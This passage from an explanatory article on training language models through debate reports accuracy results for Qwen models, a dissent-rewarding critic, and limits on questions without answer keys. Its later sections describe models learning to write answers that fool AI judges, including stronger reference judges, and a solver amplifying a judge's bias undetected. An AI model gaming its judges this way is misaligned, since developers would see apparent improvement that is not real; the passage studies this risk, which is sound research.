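| Qwen2.5-3B, with self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, with self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

For the two larger models, debate had almost no effect after ordinary training but added 3.5 and 4.9 points after training with self-debate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate of changes from wrong answers to right ones, minus the rate of changes from right to wrong, also rose from 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. A shortened self-debate run that used fewer resources than the ordinary training still led to better results in debate, so extra computation doesn't explain the gains. On most of the problem sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds of debate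 and then fell, as Liu and colleagues' theory predicts.

Even with an answer key, this training skips any problem where all the sampled solutions are wrong. If the model makes the same mistake every time, it can correct that mistake only through what it learns from other problems.

*MADA-RL* (2026) goes further in rewarding dissent. It trains a critic that reads several models' answers and gives its own. The central part of the critic's training signal is twice the difference between its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the models' average accuracy. A right answer counts for 2 if all the models were wrong and for 0 if they were all right. A wrong answer counts for −1.6 if 80% of the models were right. This is nearly the reverse of a consensus target, and it requires an answer key to identify the questions the group gets wrong.

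### Questions without an answer key

Because maths problems have known answers, researchers can see when reward and accuracy diverge. The experiments establish that training can teach a model to exploit a judge, and that a critic can sometimes prevent this. They can't establish how often either would happen on a question without a known answer, such as whether a city should ban cars from its centre.

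Mathematics probably makes judging easier in one way, because a critic can point to a false step and the judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect that without an objective answer, a judge would find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds plausible. But their task was unusually hard in another way. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Even after finding a flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem.

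Liu and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on other tasks, with mixed results. After debate, the 4-billion-parameter model answered questions about common sense and medicine better with self-debate training than with ordinary training. But when it had to pick which of two replies people preferred, it was right 48.9% of the time after debate, which is about chance. On news summaries, each round of debate made the output less similar to the reference summaries. Similarity is a crude measure of quality, but neither result suggests that skill in mathematical debate carries over to tasks that depend on taste.

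On a disputed question, debate training could also turn a judge's slight preference into a solver's firm belief. Suppose a judge hears equally good arguments about the car ban and sides with "yes" 60% of the time. A solver then earns an average reward of 0.6 for arguing "yes" and 0.4 for arguing "no". Under the idealised update formula from the theory of majority-vote rewards, each update with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of "yes" by e² ≈ 7.4. A solver that started undecided would choose "yes" 88% of the time after one update and 98% after two. It would not need to impersonate the judge or invent quotations, so a developer who looked for such tricks would find nothing wrong.

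Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by training with smaller models and using a stronger model, kept out of the training, in place of an answer key. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against one set of judges also scored well with a stronger reference judge by learning to write answers that fool judges. These answers also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. A stronger judge used in place of an answer key can therefore share the weaknesses of the one used in training, in which case a model that had only learned to fool judges would appear to have improved.

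Forecasting questions would avoid this problem because their answers eventually become known. Researchers could train a model on debates about next year's elections or prices and later count how many forecasts came true. For disputes about values, they would first have to agree on what makes one answer better than another.
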